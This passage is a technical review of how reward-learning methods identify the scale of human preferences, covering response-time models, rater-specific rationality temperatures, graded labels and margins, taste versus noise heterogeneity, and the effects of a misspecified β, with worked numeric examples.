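Most researchers who use response times in preference learning want to learn from fewer answers, which doesn't require knowing the reward scale. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an online shop whose customers skip nearly every product. Their choices barely distinguish a product they mildly dislike from one they hate, but they tend to skip the hated one faster.

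Their method codes each choice as +1 or −1 and divides the average choice by the average decision time. A linear regression on these ratios estimates the customer's feature weights divided by the boundary. A logistic regression on the choices estimates the weights multiplied by twice the boundary. Neither regression gives the weights themselves, but with enough data both rank the products correctly, which is sufficient for the aim of finding the best product.

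Li and colleagues fitted the diffusion model to participants in three existing datasets and then simulated how those people would answer new questions. Including decision times consistently reduced mistakes in finding the best option. They also tried a method based on the square-root formula that isolates the drift, but it performed less consistently. The simulated answers followed the diffusion model by construction, so the simulations didn't test whether real raters' answers do.

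Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, develop a training loss for larger reward models. They prove that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, the error from learning from choices alone can grow exponentially with the size of the rewards, because raters with strong preferences almost always choose the same option. Adding response times makes the error grow much more slowly. In a simulation with 2,000 comparisons, raising the boundary from 0.5 to 2.5 increased the mean squared error from 13.1 to 20.2 with choices alone, but only from 9.3 to 10.1 with their method.

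When the boundary is unknown, Sawarni and colleagues' method learns only the reward divided by the boundary. This ratio is enough for choosing the best response but not for weighing the reward against a penalty whose size is already fixed, although they write that it is enough for any standard task that involves learning from human feedback. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) fixes every rater's boundaries at ½ and −½ instead of estimating them. With unit noise, this sets β to 1 for everyone, so the response times help to estimate rewards but cannot show that one rater is more cautious than another.

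Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, try to estimate the distance to the boundary, b. They rely on very fast answers, because over a short enough time the drift hardly matters and the chance of answering depends mostly on b. They average e^(−qt) over all the answers, where t is the response time and q is large enough that slow answers count for almost nothing. As q grows, −log(average)/√(2q) approaches b.

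This works even if every rater has different preferences and answers only once, provided that they all share the same boundary and the noise is 1. The researchers prove that enough choices and response times then determine the average drift, including its size. If the boundaries differ, the estimated boundary approaches the lowest in the group, so if some raters have a boundary of 1 and others 2, the method would treat everyone as having a boundary of 1. Echenique and colleagues suggest estimating a separate boundary for each observable group, such as people who use the same interface.

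Reading time is another problem, because even a constant delay before the rater starts deciding would make their main estimator of the boundary grow without limit. They give a corrected version for constant delays but leave randomly varying delays for future work. This matters for chatbots because longer responses take longer to read.

The method was tested on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. The true boundary was unknown, so the test compared only the direction of the estimated weights, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. The method scored about 0.998, compared with 0.993–0.994 for the Bradley–Terry model. The human data therefore support the relative weights, while the claim about size rests on proofs and simulations.

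### Ranking comparisons by strength

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) makes the weaker assumption that a rater's faster choices tend to reflect stronger preferences than the same rater's slower ones. If a rater answers three comparisons in 1.2, 1.7 and 2.3 seconds, the method ranks those preferences from strongest to weakest in that order. It never compares response times across raters.

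The method then fits rewards with the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of Boltzmann choices. The first choice is the strongest preference, the second is the strongest of those left, and so on. Each item in the ranking is the difference in reward between a chosen option and a rejected one, except the last, which is a dummy with a difference of zero. If a ranking contains only one real comparison, the training loss is the same as for Bradley–Terry.

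Ranking differences in this way can reveal the spacing of the rewards. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 1955 result by Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet that such rankings can determine utilities up to a linear transformation, which leaves the scale free. The assumed noise in the Plackett–Luce model sets the size of the fitted rewards, as it does in Bradley–Terry. Kaufmann and colleagues measure success by the correlation between the true and predicted sizes of the differences, which also doesn't depend on scale.

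In simulations, they gave groups of raters different speeds, and ResponseRank matched the Bradley–Terry model with only 61–83% of the data. The results were more mixed on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared chatbot responses and four people judged each pair. The researchers trained reward models with three different signals of strength and tested them on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2:

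| Signal of strength | Result compared with Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|
| Agreement among the four raters | 3.0 percentage points better |
| Stated strength ("clear" or "slight") | 0.6 points better, not statistically significant |
| Response time | No benefit |

The recorded times may have been a poor signal because the crowdworkers also had to rate the strength of each preference and justify it. Agreement worked best, but it is a choice frequency because it counts how many of four people picked the same response. It may help a model learn from the data without providing a new unit.

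### Graded labels and margins

Raters can also say how strong a preference is. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared chatbot responses to their own questions on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again. They preferred the same response in 34 of the 46 pairs (73.9%) where they had first rated one "much better", and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had rated one "slightly better". This difference would be expected if the labels reflect strength, but with so few pairs it could be chance.

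Graded labels still don't fix the scale by themselves. Suppose a rater perceives the difference between two returns with logistic noise, and says "much better" when it seems larger than some threshold t. Then

P(B much better than C) = σ(β(G_B − G_C − t))

If β is 1, the true difference is 1 and t is 2, the rater prefers B 73% of the time and calls it much better 27% of the time. Both percentages stay the same if β is 0.1, the difference is 10 and t is 20. A modeller can use the labels to measure the true difference in units of t, the difference that this rater calls "much better" half the time. But to express the true difference in any other unit, the modeller has to assume a value for t.

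Some developers add a margin to the training loss to account for how strongly raters prefer one trajectory to another. The usual loss is −log σ(d), where d is the chosen trajectory's return minus the rejected trajectory's. With a margin of m, it becomes −log σ(d − m), so the two returns must be further apart to give the same loss. When raters choose B over C in 73 of 100 comparisons, using a margin of 1 for every answer raises the fitted difference from about 1 to 1.6, and a margin of 3 raises it to 3.5. A developer who assigns 1 to "slightly better" and 3 to "much better" therefore chooses much of the reward scale by hand.

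A reward model can also calculate margins itself. Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025) note in *ChARM* that earlier methods often required someone to annotate a margin for every pair, which is expensive. Their reward model for role-playing chatbots instead bases the margin on how much more likely it is to generate the chosen response than the rejected one. Together with a second technique that adds unlabelled dialogues to the training data, this improved preference rankings by 13% over the Bradley–Terry model. The margin may improve training, but it adds no evidence about how strongly people prefer one response to the other.

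People use rating scales differently. One rater may call every visible improvement "much better", while another saves the label for large ones. The numbers are also hard to interpret. Whitfill and Slocum argue that a rating of 5 out of 5 isn't meaningfully five times as good as a rating of 1. ResponseRank avoids the differences between raters by comparing stated strengths only within each rater's answers, so it can't show whether one rater's preferences are stronger overall than another's.

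### From one rater to several

A unit that works for one rater may not mean the same thing for another. Comparing the sizes of their rewards requires a further assumption:

| Evidence | Unit for one rater | What must be the same for all raters |
|---|---|---|
| Told rewards | One point | How much a point matters |
| Money | One dollar | How much a dollar matters |
| Response times | The noise in one second of deciding | The amount of noise |
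| Graded labels | The gap that earns "much better" | The threshold for using the label |

If calibration gives two raters a β of 0.5 per point each, and their choices imply that a cup is worth 3.9 points to one and 1.5 to the other, both estimates may be accurate. But we can conclude that the first rater cares more about cups only if we also assume that a point matters equally to both.

Anyone who wants to average people's rewards must make this assumption. Echenique and colleagues connect it to Arrow's theorem, which shows that no voting procedure based only on rankings can satisfy a few basic conditions of fairness and efficiency. Averaging avoids the theorem's conclusion only if one person's utility differences are comparable with another's. Their method gets this comparability from the shared boundary and noise, and they acknowledge that a shared boundary amounts to a common temperature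 in the Bradley–Terry model.

Van Maanen and Miletić show that a study's conclusions can depend on which quantity the researcher holds constant. They used a relative of the diffusion model to reanalyse an experiment that compared people's sense of timing with how they made simple choices. When they assumed that everyone had the same noise, people with better timing appeared to be more cautious. When they instead assumed equal caution, these people appeared to gather evidence for the wrong answer more slowly. Both versions fit the data equally well, so they couldn't tell from the fit which assumption was right.

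*Neither measurement error nor speed–accuracy trade-offs explain the difficulty of establishing attentional control as a psychometric construct* reports that people who were cautious in one attention task tended to be cautious in others. This held in nearly all the datasets it examined, though the exceptions included one of older adults. The finding offers some hope that a rater's calibration can carry over from one task to another, although none of these tasks involved preferences. It doesn't support giving every rater the same boundary, because it implies that some people are consistently more cautious than others.

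Van Maanen and Miletić suggest fixing only the group's average for one parameter and letting individuals vary around it. This is more realistic than assuming everyone is identical. But if a rater's choices are unusually consistent, the prior still determines how much of that consistency the model attributes to stronger preferences and how much to less noise.

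## When noise differs between raters and questions

If every answer shares the same unknown β, the ratios between fitted rewards are unaffected, because β cancels when one reward is divided by another. If β differs between questions or raters, it no longer cancels, and the fitted rewards can have the wrong proportions as well as the wrong scale.

### Two kinds of question

Suppose a rater values an extra cup and an extra plate equally, with a reward of 1 for each. Some questions compare clips that differ by one cup, and others compare clips that differ by one plate. The rater often misses the plates because they are white, like the table, so β is only 0.5 for questions about plates, compared with 2 for questions about cups.

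| Question | True reward | β | Chooses the extra item | Log-odds | Fitted reward if β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra cup | 1 | 2 | 88% | 2 | 2 |
| Extra plate | 1 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A modeller who assumes that β is always 1 will conclude that a cup is worth four times as much as a plate. A different shared β would change both rewards but not their ratio. The fitted rewards are 2 for one cup and 1.5 for three plates, so a robot trained on them that has time to deliver only one or the other will deliver the cup, even though the rater would value the three plates three times as much.

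The modeller can't detect the error from these answers, because the model has a separate reward for each kind of question and so fits both choice rates exactly. More answers of the same kind would only make the modeller more confident in the wrong ratio. Asking the rater to choose between an extra cup and an extra plate would expose the error. The fitted rewards predict that the rater chooses the cup 82% of the time, but a rater who values the two equally chooses it 50% of the time, whatever β is for that question.

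### Two kinds of rater

Now suppose two raters agree that A, B and C have returns of 3, 1 and 0, but one has a β of 0.5 and the other a β of 2. Each gives half the answers for every pair, and the modeller pools them without recording who gave which. The pooled choice rate is the average of the two raters' rates:

| Comparison | True difference | Rater with β = 0.5 | Rater with β = 2 | Pooled | Pooled log-odds |
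|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B over C | 1 | 62.2% | 88.1% | 75.2% | 1.11 |
| A over B | 2 | 73.1% | 98.2% | 85.7% | 1.79 |
| A over C | 3 | 81.8% | 99.8% | 90.8% | 2.28 |

The pooled log-odds grow more slowly than the true differences. Tripling the difference from 1 to 3 only doubles the log-odds, because nearly all the remaining mistakes come from the careless rater. For very small differences, the pool behaves like one rater with the average β of 1.25. For very large differences, each further unit of return adds only about 0.5 to the log-odds, as it would for the careless rater alone.

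Pooling the raters also stops the log-odds from adding up. The pooled log-odds for A over B and B over C sum to about 2.9, but those for A over C are 2.28, so no set of returns fits all three rates under the Bradley–Terry model. Each rater's own log-odds do add up (1 + 0.5 = 1.5 for one and 4 + 2 = 6 for the other).

A modeller who fits the model anyway, with equally many answers for each pair, gets returns of about 2.60 for A, 0.99 for B and 0 for C. B then appears to be 38% of the way from C to A instead of 33%. This modest error can change decisions. A gamble that gives A 35% of the time and C otherwise has a true expected return of 1.05, slightly more than B's return of 1. Under the fitted returns, the gamble is worth 0.91 and B is worth 0.99, so the agent would choose B.

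Real people can differ by more than the two raters in this example. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* reanalyses an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the true difference each time. One step of difference added 0.45 to the log-odds of a correct answer for the least sensitive person and 2.70 for the most sensitive, a factor of six. Judging a robot's behaviour is a different task, and nobody can measure the true differences there as directly.

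The same paper tests whether log-odds add up in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two chatbots. It uses 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models, excluding ties. About 4.2% of the variation in log-odds was inconsistent with any single set of scores, compared with 2.5% expected from sampling noise (p = 0.008). Counting each tie as half a win for both models weakened the result (p = 0.06). Differences in β could have caused the inconsistency, but so could differences in what people wanted, because the votes came from many people and many prompts.

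### A separate β for every pair

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* gives a reason to expect β to vary even for one rater. It draws on the theory of rational inattention, in which information takes effort to acquire and people acquire less of it when the effort is greater. In this theory, β is 1 divided by the effort that information requires, so it falls when the relevant difference is hard to see. A comparison can then be close to 50–50 because the two options are almost equally good, or because one is much better in a way that few raters notice, as when two chatbot answers read equally well but one contains a subtle error in a drug dose. The Bradley–Terry model treats both cases as small differences in reward.

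Proposition 3 of the paper shows how little the choice rates reveal if β can be different for every pair. Take any returns that put the options in the order that most answers favour, and set

β for the pair = log-odds / difference in return

Every choice rate then fits exactly. For example, all of these explanations fit log-odds of 2 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 3 for A over C:

| Returns of A, B and C | β for A and B | β for B and C | β for A and C |
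|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3, 2.9, 0 | 20 | 0.34 | 1 |
| 100, 1, 0 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.03 |

So if nothing limits how β varies, the noisy choices reveal no more about the returns than a noiseless ranking would. The first row's greater simplicity isn't evidence about how hard a rater found each pair.

The comparisons don't determine the order of the returns either if raters can also have a default tendency towards one option, such as the one shown first or the one with neater formatting. The proposition allows for this tendency with a number for each pair, which is added to the log-odds independently of the returns. Returns of 0, 1 and 3, the reverse of the true order, then fit with β = 1 and defaults of 3, 3 and 6. The paper concludes that a Bayesian prior, a larger reward model or more answers of the same kind cannot recover the true reward on their own.

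A modeller who ignores these differences and fits a single β can get the order wrong even when most answers favour the better option in every pair. An example in the paper can be applied to A, B and C. Suppose β is 2 for B and C, 0.2 for A and B, and 0.13 for A and C. Raters then choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time and B over C 88% of the time. With equally many answers for each pair, the fitted returns are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. B gets the highest fitted return because raters choose it over C so often, even though A is better and raters usually choose A over B.

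### Do people differ in taste or in noise?

If raters agree about the rewards, recording who gave each answer solves the pooling problem. But raters may differ in what they value as well as in how consistently they choose. Econometricians call the first difference taste heterogeneity and the second scale heterogeneity, and have argued about whether a statistical model can separate them.

In *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, Denzil Fiebig and colleagues combine the two. The simplest form of their model gives person n a weight on feature k of

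sₙ × (aₖ + dₙₖ)

where aₖ is the average weight, dₙₖ is how far this person's taste departs from the average, and sₙ multiplies all of the person's weights at once. A person with a low sₙ chooses more randomly. The model assumes that sₙ follows a log-normal distribution, meaning that its logarithm is normally distributed, while the dₙₖ are normally distributed themselves. Setting every sₙ to 1 gives the usual mixed logit model, in which only tastes vary. Setting every dₙₖ to 0 gives a model in which only noise varies.

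Fiebig and colleagues compared these models on ten sets of survey choices about medical procedures, mobile phones, pizza delivery, holidays and charge cards. By the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards fit but penalises extra parameters, the combined model scored best on seven data sets and the noise-only model on the other three. The improvement came partly from people who decide almost entirely on one feature and people whose choices look nearly random, both of whom normally distributed tastes describe badly. Varying noise alone accounted for more of the improvement in the medical and phone surveys than in the others, perhaps because those choices are more complicated.

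The paper acknowledges that noise and the overall size of the weights are confounded. Its argument therefore depends on the shape of the variation across people, and this is what Hess and Rose attack. They analysed 17,020 choices by 2,197 people in Denmark between two routes that differed in travel time and cost. The log-likelihood measures fit, and values closer to zero are better:

| How people's weights vary | Parameters | Log-likelihood |
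|---|---|---|
| Normal tastes, correlated | 5 | −9,653.97 |
| Normal tastes, correlated, plus varying noise | 6 | −9,347.30 |
| Log-normal tastes, correlated | 5 | −9,326.70 |
| Log-normal tastes, uncorrelated, plus varying noise | 5 | −9,326.45 |

The model in the second row fits much better than the one in the first, with only one extra parameter. The improvement could come from some people choosing more noisily than others, which is how earlier researchers would have interpreted it. But multiplying a normal taste by a log-normal sₙ also gives the weights a more flexible distribution, which might fit better even if everyone were equally noisy.

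The last two rows remove this difference. The product of two log-normal quantities is also log-normal, so both models allow the same distributions of weights, and they fit equally well apart from simulation error. The link between people's time and cost weights comes from related tastes in one model and from differences in noise in the other.

Choosing the wrong explanation for differences between people can change the estimates. A model with no variation between people gave an estimate of 37.91 kroner for the value of an hour of travel time. When Hess and Rose assumed that everyone had the same tastes and only the noise varied, the estimate was 8.65 kroner.

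Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, explain that varying noise creates correlation between weights by making all of a person's weights large or small together, but that tastes can also create correlation. Consumers who respond strongly to rebates on efficient appliances may also respond strongly to cheap loans. Others dislike borrowing and want only the rebate, which lowers the correlation. If the overall correlation between the two weights is 0.3, nobody can determine from the choices how much of it comes from noise.

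With K features there are K(K − 1)/2 correlations between weights, or 45 for ten features. The usual version of Fiebig and colleagues' model replaces them all with one parameter, the spread of sₙ. Hess and Train point out that this parameter captures correlation from any source. If the model also allows tastes to be correlated, only the assumed distributions separate taste from noise, and the estimated spread of sₙ reflects any variation that looks more log-normal than normal.

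Hess and Rose's argument is hard to dispute, since the last two rows are algebraically equivalent. The combined model can still be useful for predicting choices, where its more flexible distribution is an advantage. But a modeller who estimates a separate β for each rater can't assume that the results measure how careful the raters are.

### Giving each rater a β

Most reward-learning work on this problem avoids the econometricians' difficulty by assuming that everyone shares one reward function. In the simplest version, described by Liu and colleagues, rater j chooses trajectory 1 with probability

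σ(βⱼ(G₁ − G₂))

This model perfectly fits the two raters whose answers were pooled above. One rater's log-odds are four times the other's for every pair, so that rater's β must be four times as large. The difference can't be explained by that rater caring four times as much about everything, because the model assumes that both raters share the same reward.

Some researchers also use βⱼ to decide which raters to ask. Liu and colleagues cite work by Oliver Daniels-Koch and Rachel Freedman (2022) among methods that send questions to the raters whose expertise should be most useful. A higher β always makes it easier to find out which of two trajectories is better. A bound in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* implies that identifying the better trajectory 95% of the time takes at least 4 answers if β times the difference in return is 1, but at least 325 if it is 0.1.

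A less careful rater's answers can reveal more about how much better one trajectory is than another. When β is known, one answer carries β²p(1 − p) of statistical information about the difference in return, where p is the choice probability. If the true difference is 1, an answer from a careful rater with β = 2 carries about seven times as much information as one from a less careful rater with β = 0.5. If the difference is 3, the less careful rater's answer carries nearly four times as much, because the careful rater almost always gives the same answer.

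A single β for each rater may still be too simple, since someone can be reliable about code but unreliable about medicine. Liu and colleagues describe newer models in which β depends on the type of prompt, or on facts about the rater such as demographics. Models that use facts about the rater must also assume that those facts don't affect what the rater values. For example, if older raters have smaller log-odds on every question, they might be less consistent, or they might care less about the features in the model.

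Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for a different kind of variation between raters, in how they use a rating scale. The method takes an existing reward model and fits a line for each person:

score from 0 to 100 = slope × predicted reward + offset + error

Most people give too few ratings to estimate their own line precisely, so the method moves each estimate towards the population average. Suppose true slopes have a variance of 1 across people, and one person's estimated slope has a sampling variance of 3. The method then gives that person's own estimate a weight of 1/(1 + 3), or a quarter, and the population average a weight of three quarters.

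Raj tested this on 1,394 people from PRISM, each with at least six ratings. The typical prediction error fell from 25.5 points with one line for everybody to 23.7 with unadjusted personal lines and 23.3 with adjusted ones, a total reduction of 8.6%. The share of pairs that the model put in the right order stayed at 68.3%, because a line with a positive slope never changes which response a person is predicted to prefer.

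The gain is weak evidence about β. Much of it came from the offsets, which cancel when the same person compares two responses, and part of it appeared even when Raj shuffled the predicted rewards so that they carried no information. The slope multiplies the reward, as βⱼ does, but a steep slope could mean that a person feels strongly or just that they use more of the scale. The method also worsened predictions for two of the three Llama-family reward models that Raj trained on coherence scores.

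### Lowering β when an answer looks biased

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give each individual answer its own β. One of their examples is the Linda problem, in which people read about a woman with a history of activism and often judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A language model estimates the probability D that the response a rater chose reflects such a bias, and the method sets

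β = σ(k(θ − D))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to a half, and k controls how sharply it falls.

Suppose three raters choose a biased response and one chooses an unbiased response. With β fixed at 1, the fitted reward is 1.1 higher for the biased response. Now let D be 0.9 for the biased choices and 0.1 for the unbiased one, with θ = 0.5 and k = 10. This gives a β of about 0.02 for each biased choice and 0.98 for the unbiased one. The fitted reward is then 3.6 higher for the unbiased response, even though only one rater chose it.

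The experiments used real test questions but simulated raters, who preferred the biased response three times out of four. On about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases, a language model trained with the adjusted β gave the unbiased answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before this training and about 1.7% after training with a fixed β of 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1. Choosing β at random for each question did no better than fixing it. The results depended heavily on how accurately the judge detected each bias. The share of unbiased answers rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most one point for the four where its accuracy was below 55%.

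So the method can work well when another model can identify unreliable answers, although these experiments don't show how well a judge would handle the biases of real raters. The method is better understood as a way of weighting answers than as a model of how people choose. In the Bradley–Terry model, a low β makes a rater choose nearly at random, but these simulated raters usually chose the worse response, which no positive β can explain. Because β also depends on which response the rater chose, the probabilities of the two choices don't have to add up to 100%. In the example with four raters, they are 97% and 48%.

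The size of the fitted difference also depends on how the modeller tunes the method. Reducing k from 10 to 5 lowers it from 3.6 to 1.4, even though the answers are the same. Horter and colleagues chose k and θ by how well the reward model distinguished unbiased from biased responses, which tests the order of the rewards but not their scale.

### Mixing rewards and temperatures

A modeller who doesn't want to assume a shared reward can sort people into groups. *TRAIL-IRL* (Zhu, Fang and Zheng, 2026) does this for demonstrations, where the learner watches someone act instead of asking for comparisons. The model has K reward functions and H temperatures, and each trajectory comes from one pairing of a reward function with a temperature. Two rewards and two temperatures give four groups, so a consistent traveller and an erratic one can have the same destination.

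Zhu and colleagues fix the scale by requiring every reward function to have a length of 1. They also centre the rewards in each state to remove potential shaping. Their Theorem 3.5 shows that the probabilities of long enough trajectories determine the rewards, the temperatures, the number of each and the size of every group. The theorem requires the modeller to know how actions lead to new states, and every state to be reachable from every other. It also assumes that nobody's reward or temperature changes during a trajectory.

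When K and H are known, trajectories are long enough if they have at least 2KH × (number of states) − 1 steps. Simulations on a grid of 80 cells came close to these conditions. With 300 trajectories of 1,000 steps each, the method found the correct numbers of rewards and temperatures in 90–100% of runs, depending on the set-up.

Zhu and colleagues also applied the model to 140 autumn migrations by 79 white storks. BIC favoured four reward functions and three temperatures (0.54, 0.80 and 1.05). The best model with a single temperature scored 179 points worse, which is strong evidence for more than one temperature. The evidence for four reward functions instead of three was weak, with a gap of less than two points. The theorem doesn't guarantee these estimates, because with 7,893 map cells its condition requires about 189,000 daily steps per bird, and the data had about 74. The estimates could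 still be right, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

Even if the estimates are right, the temperatures are comparable between groups only because every reward function has the same length. If the storks in one group cared twice as much about where they went, their estimated temperature would be half as high. A high temperature may also reflect purposeful behavior that the reward function doesn't capture. Birds with higher temperatures flew less directly but tended to be further ahead on the route, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that these leaders were searching for rising air that the birds behind could then use. The reward function had no feature for rising air, so such a search would look random. Hess and Train similarly define differences in noise as differences in how strongly people respond to things that the model leaves out.

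### Restrictions that restore identification

Each of these methods limits how β can vary. Some combinations of limits are enough for unlimited comparisons to determine the relative rewards:

| Assumption about β | What else has to hold | What the choices determine |
|---|---|---|
| The same for every answer | Comparisons link all the trajectories | Relative differences in return |
| One value for each rater | Raters share a reward function and answer overlapping questions, and the modeller knows who answered | Relative differences in return, and the ratios between raters' β values |
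| One value for each kind of question | One kind of question trades every feature against the others | Relative weights of the features, and the ratios between the β values |
| One value for each rater, with different reward functions | Each rater answers enough questions, and every reward function has the same assumed length | Each rater's relative rewards, and β in units of that length |

Only the last row fixes the scale of the rewards, and it does so by assumption. All four rows also assume that raters have no default tendency to favour one option, such as a consistent preference for short answers.

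The overlap in the second row is essential. If the careful rater answers all the questions about cups and the careless rater answers all the questions about plates, the fitted rewards have the same false ratio of 4 to 1 as in the first example, even if the modeller knows who answered each question. If both raters also answer one question about the same extra cup, the modeller can infer from their log-odds of 2 and 0.5 that one β is four times the other, and correct the reward for plates.

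Comparisons that split 50–50 can show relative value even when β varies freely from pair to pair. If a rater with no default tendency chooses one cup over one plate exactly half the time, the two must be equally valuable for any β above zero. Finding how many plates the rater chooses over one cup half the time therefore gives the ratio of their values without any assumption about how noise varies, as long as β isn't zero. At zero, the rater can't see the difference and every comparison looks like a tie.

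Hess and Rose suggest explaining differences in noise with measured facts about the person or the task, or adding a second kind of measurement. Random assignment could make the first approach more convincing. If researchers randomly choose which raters have to hurry, the hurried raters should have the same tastes on average as the others. If all their log-odds are half as large, hurrying probably halved β, though it might also have made people care less about the task. Response times are one possible second measurement. In the experiment with rotated bars, people took 2.2 seconds on average when the two bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest, so a slow answer was some evidence that the difference was small.

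## What a wrong temperature does to the inferred reward

Even if β is the same for every answer, the modeller may assume a wrong value, β̂. If β̂ is higher than β, the assumed temperature is too low, and the modeller overestimates how carefully the rater chooses. If β̂ is lower than β, the modeller attributes too much of the rater's behaviour to chance.

How much harm this does depends mostly on which reward functions the modeller allows. If rewards may take any size, the proportions between them come out right. The rater's log-odds for a pair are β(G₁ − G₂), and the modeller divides them by β̂, so

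fitted difference in return = (β/β̂) × true difference in return

Suppose A, B and C have returns of 3, 1 and 0, and β is 1. A modeller who sets β̂ to 5 infers returns of 0.6, 0.2 and 0. B's return is still a third of the way from C's to A's, and the same policies still have the highest expected return.

Changing β̂ has the same effect on a maximum-likelihood fit even when the dataset is small or the rater doesn't follow the Bradley–Terry model. The probability of the answers depends only on β̂ times the rewards. If a reward function fits best when β̂ is 1, then dividing it by 5 gives the same probabilities when β̂ is 5, so the divided function is the best fit for that β̂.

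### When the rewards can't rescale

Many methods restrict the size of the rewards, so the rewards can't fully compensate for the error in β̂. Suppose β is 1 and a rater values an extra cup at 0.8 and an extra plate at 0.6, which gives weights of length 1. In half the questions the clips differ only by a cup, and in the rest only by a plate. With unlimited answers, the modeller finds that the rater chooses the extra cup 69.0% of the time and the extra plate 64.6%.

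A modeller who requires the weights to have length 1 and sets β̂ to 5 gets about 0.99 for the cup and 0.17 for the plate. A cup then seems worth almost six plates, when it is really worth one and a third. A robot trained on these weights would deliver one cup rather than five plates, although the rater values the five plates almost four times as much.

The distortion arises because the model has to be overconfident about cups, plates or both. With a β̂ of 5, the true weights predict that the rater chooses the extra cup 98.2% of the time and the extra plate 95.3% of the time, both far too high. The fitted weights predict 99.3% and 69.7%, which is slightly worse for cups but much better for plates. The average loss rises from 1.26 to 1.54 on questions about cups but falls from 1.11 to 0.66 on those about plates. The overconfidence falls mainly on cups because the rater makes fewer mistakes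 about them.

Setting β̂ to 0.2 gives weights of 0.79 and 0.61, which are almost right. With weights of length 1, the model can't predict any choice rate above 55%, and the logistic curve is nearly straight in that range, so the best weights are roughly proportional to how far each observed choice rate exceeds 50%. These differences are 19.0 and 14.6 percentage points, a ratio of 1.30, while the true weights have a ratio of 1.33.

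Fixing one of the rewards in advance causes a different distortion. Suppose the modeller already knows that a cup is worth 0.8 and uses the comparisons only to estimate the reward for a plate. If β̂ is 5, the estimate is 0.12. If β̂ is 0.2, the estimate is 3, which reverses the order of the two rewards and makes a plate seem to be worth nearly four cups.

A penalty on squared weights restricts the rewards less strictly. When β̂ rises from 1 to 5, weights a fifth as large give the same probabilities, and their penalty is 25 times smaller. The penalty therefore has less effect as β̂ increases.

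### How sure the modeller becomes

A wrong β̂ also affects how much confidence a Bayesian modeller places in the answers. Suppose A's return is either 1 higher than B's or 1 lower, and the modeller begins by treating these as equally likely. Each answer that favours A adds β̂ to the log-odds of the first hypothesis, and each answer that favours B subtracts β̂. After 4 answers for A and 6 for B, the log-odds that A is better are −2β̂:

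| Assumed β̂ | Probability that A is better |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40% |
| 1 | 12% |
| 5 | 0.005% |

Suppose A is better and β is 0.2. The rater then chooses A only 55% of the time, and about a quarter of sets of ten answers contain four or fewer for A. A modeller who knows β treats such a set as weak evidence against A, but one who sets β̂ to 5 is practically certain that A is worse.

Which hypothesis looks more likely depends only on which trajectory won more often, not on β̂. Two more answers for A would bring the probability back to 50% for any β̂ above zero, but a modeller who is 99.995% sure has little reason to collect more answers.

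This overconfidence also depends on the assumption, shared by both hypotheses, that the returns differ by exactly 1. If the difference could take any value, the best estimate with a β̂ of 5 would be log(4/6)/5, or about −0.08. The modeller would conclude that B was very slightly better, which is a much less serious mistake.

### Measuring β before learning the reward

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) tested whether calibration improves the learned reward. A simulated person first gave feedback five times according to each of four randomly chosen reward functions that the learner already knew. The learner picked the β̂ that made this feedback most probable, then used it to infer an unknown reward function from five more pieces of feedback.

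The task took place on a grid of 10 by 10 squares in four colours, with a reward for landing on each colour. The four rewards formed a vector of length 1, and the learner spread its belief over 1,000 such vectors. The researchers studied three types of feedback:

- In a comparison, the person chose the better of two trajectories.
- In a demonstration, the person moved through the grid themselves.
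- In an emergency stop, the person looked at the robot's planned route and chose where it should halt.

The measure of success was regret, which is 0 if planning with the inferred reward works as well as planning with the true reward, and 1 if it works no better than acting at random.

Calibration estimated β accurately, with average errors of 0.054 for demonstrations, 0.06 for comparisons and 0.048 for emergency stops. When the simulated person was very noisy, the calibrated learner did much better than one that always set β̂ to 1, and about as well as one that knew the true β. When the person was less noisy than a β of 1 implies, using the default raised regret only slightly. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise modellers who can't estimate β accurately to choose a value that is too low rather than too high.

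A low β̂ did increase one kind of error, the squared distance between the inferred and true rewards. The researchers attribute this to the possibility of adding a constant to every reward without changing behaviour. Another explanation is the learner's uncertainty. Its estimate was the average of all possible reward vectors, weighted by their probability, and an average of vectors that point in different directions has a length below 1. When β̂ is very low, this average becomes very short, which can make its squared error large. Its direction still follows the features that the person chose, so it can still lead to good decisions.

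### People with systematic biases

Other simulated people made systematic mistakes as well as random ones. A myopic person gave too little weight to later rewards. A person with an extremal bias focused mainly on the most intense moments, and an optimistic or pessimistic person misjudged how likely good outcomes were. Each made Boltzmann-rational choices with β = 1 based on these distorted values, so no single β could describe their choices relative to the true reward.

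Calibration still helped with demonstrations from people with the first two biases. For one simulated person who was both myopic and extremal, average regret was 0.37 with the default β̂, 0.11 with a calibrated β̂ and 0.05 with a perfect model of the biases. A low β̂ makes the learner treat some of the biased choices as noise, so they have less influence on the inferred reward.

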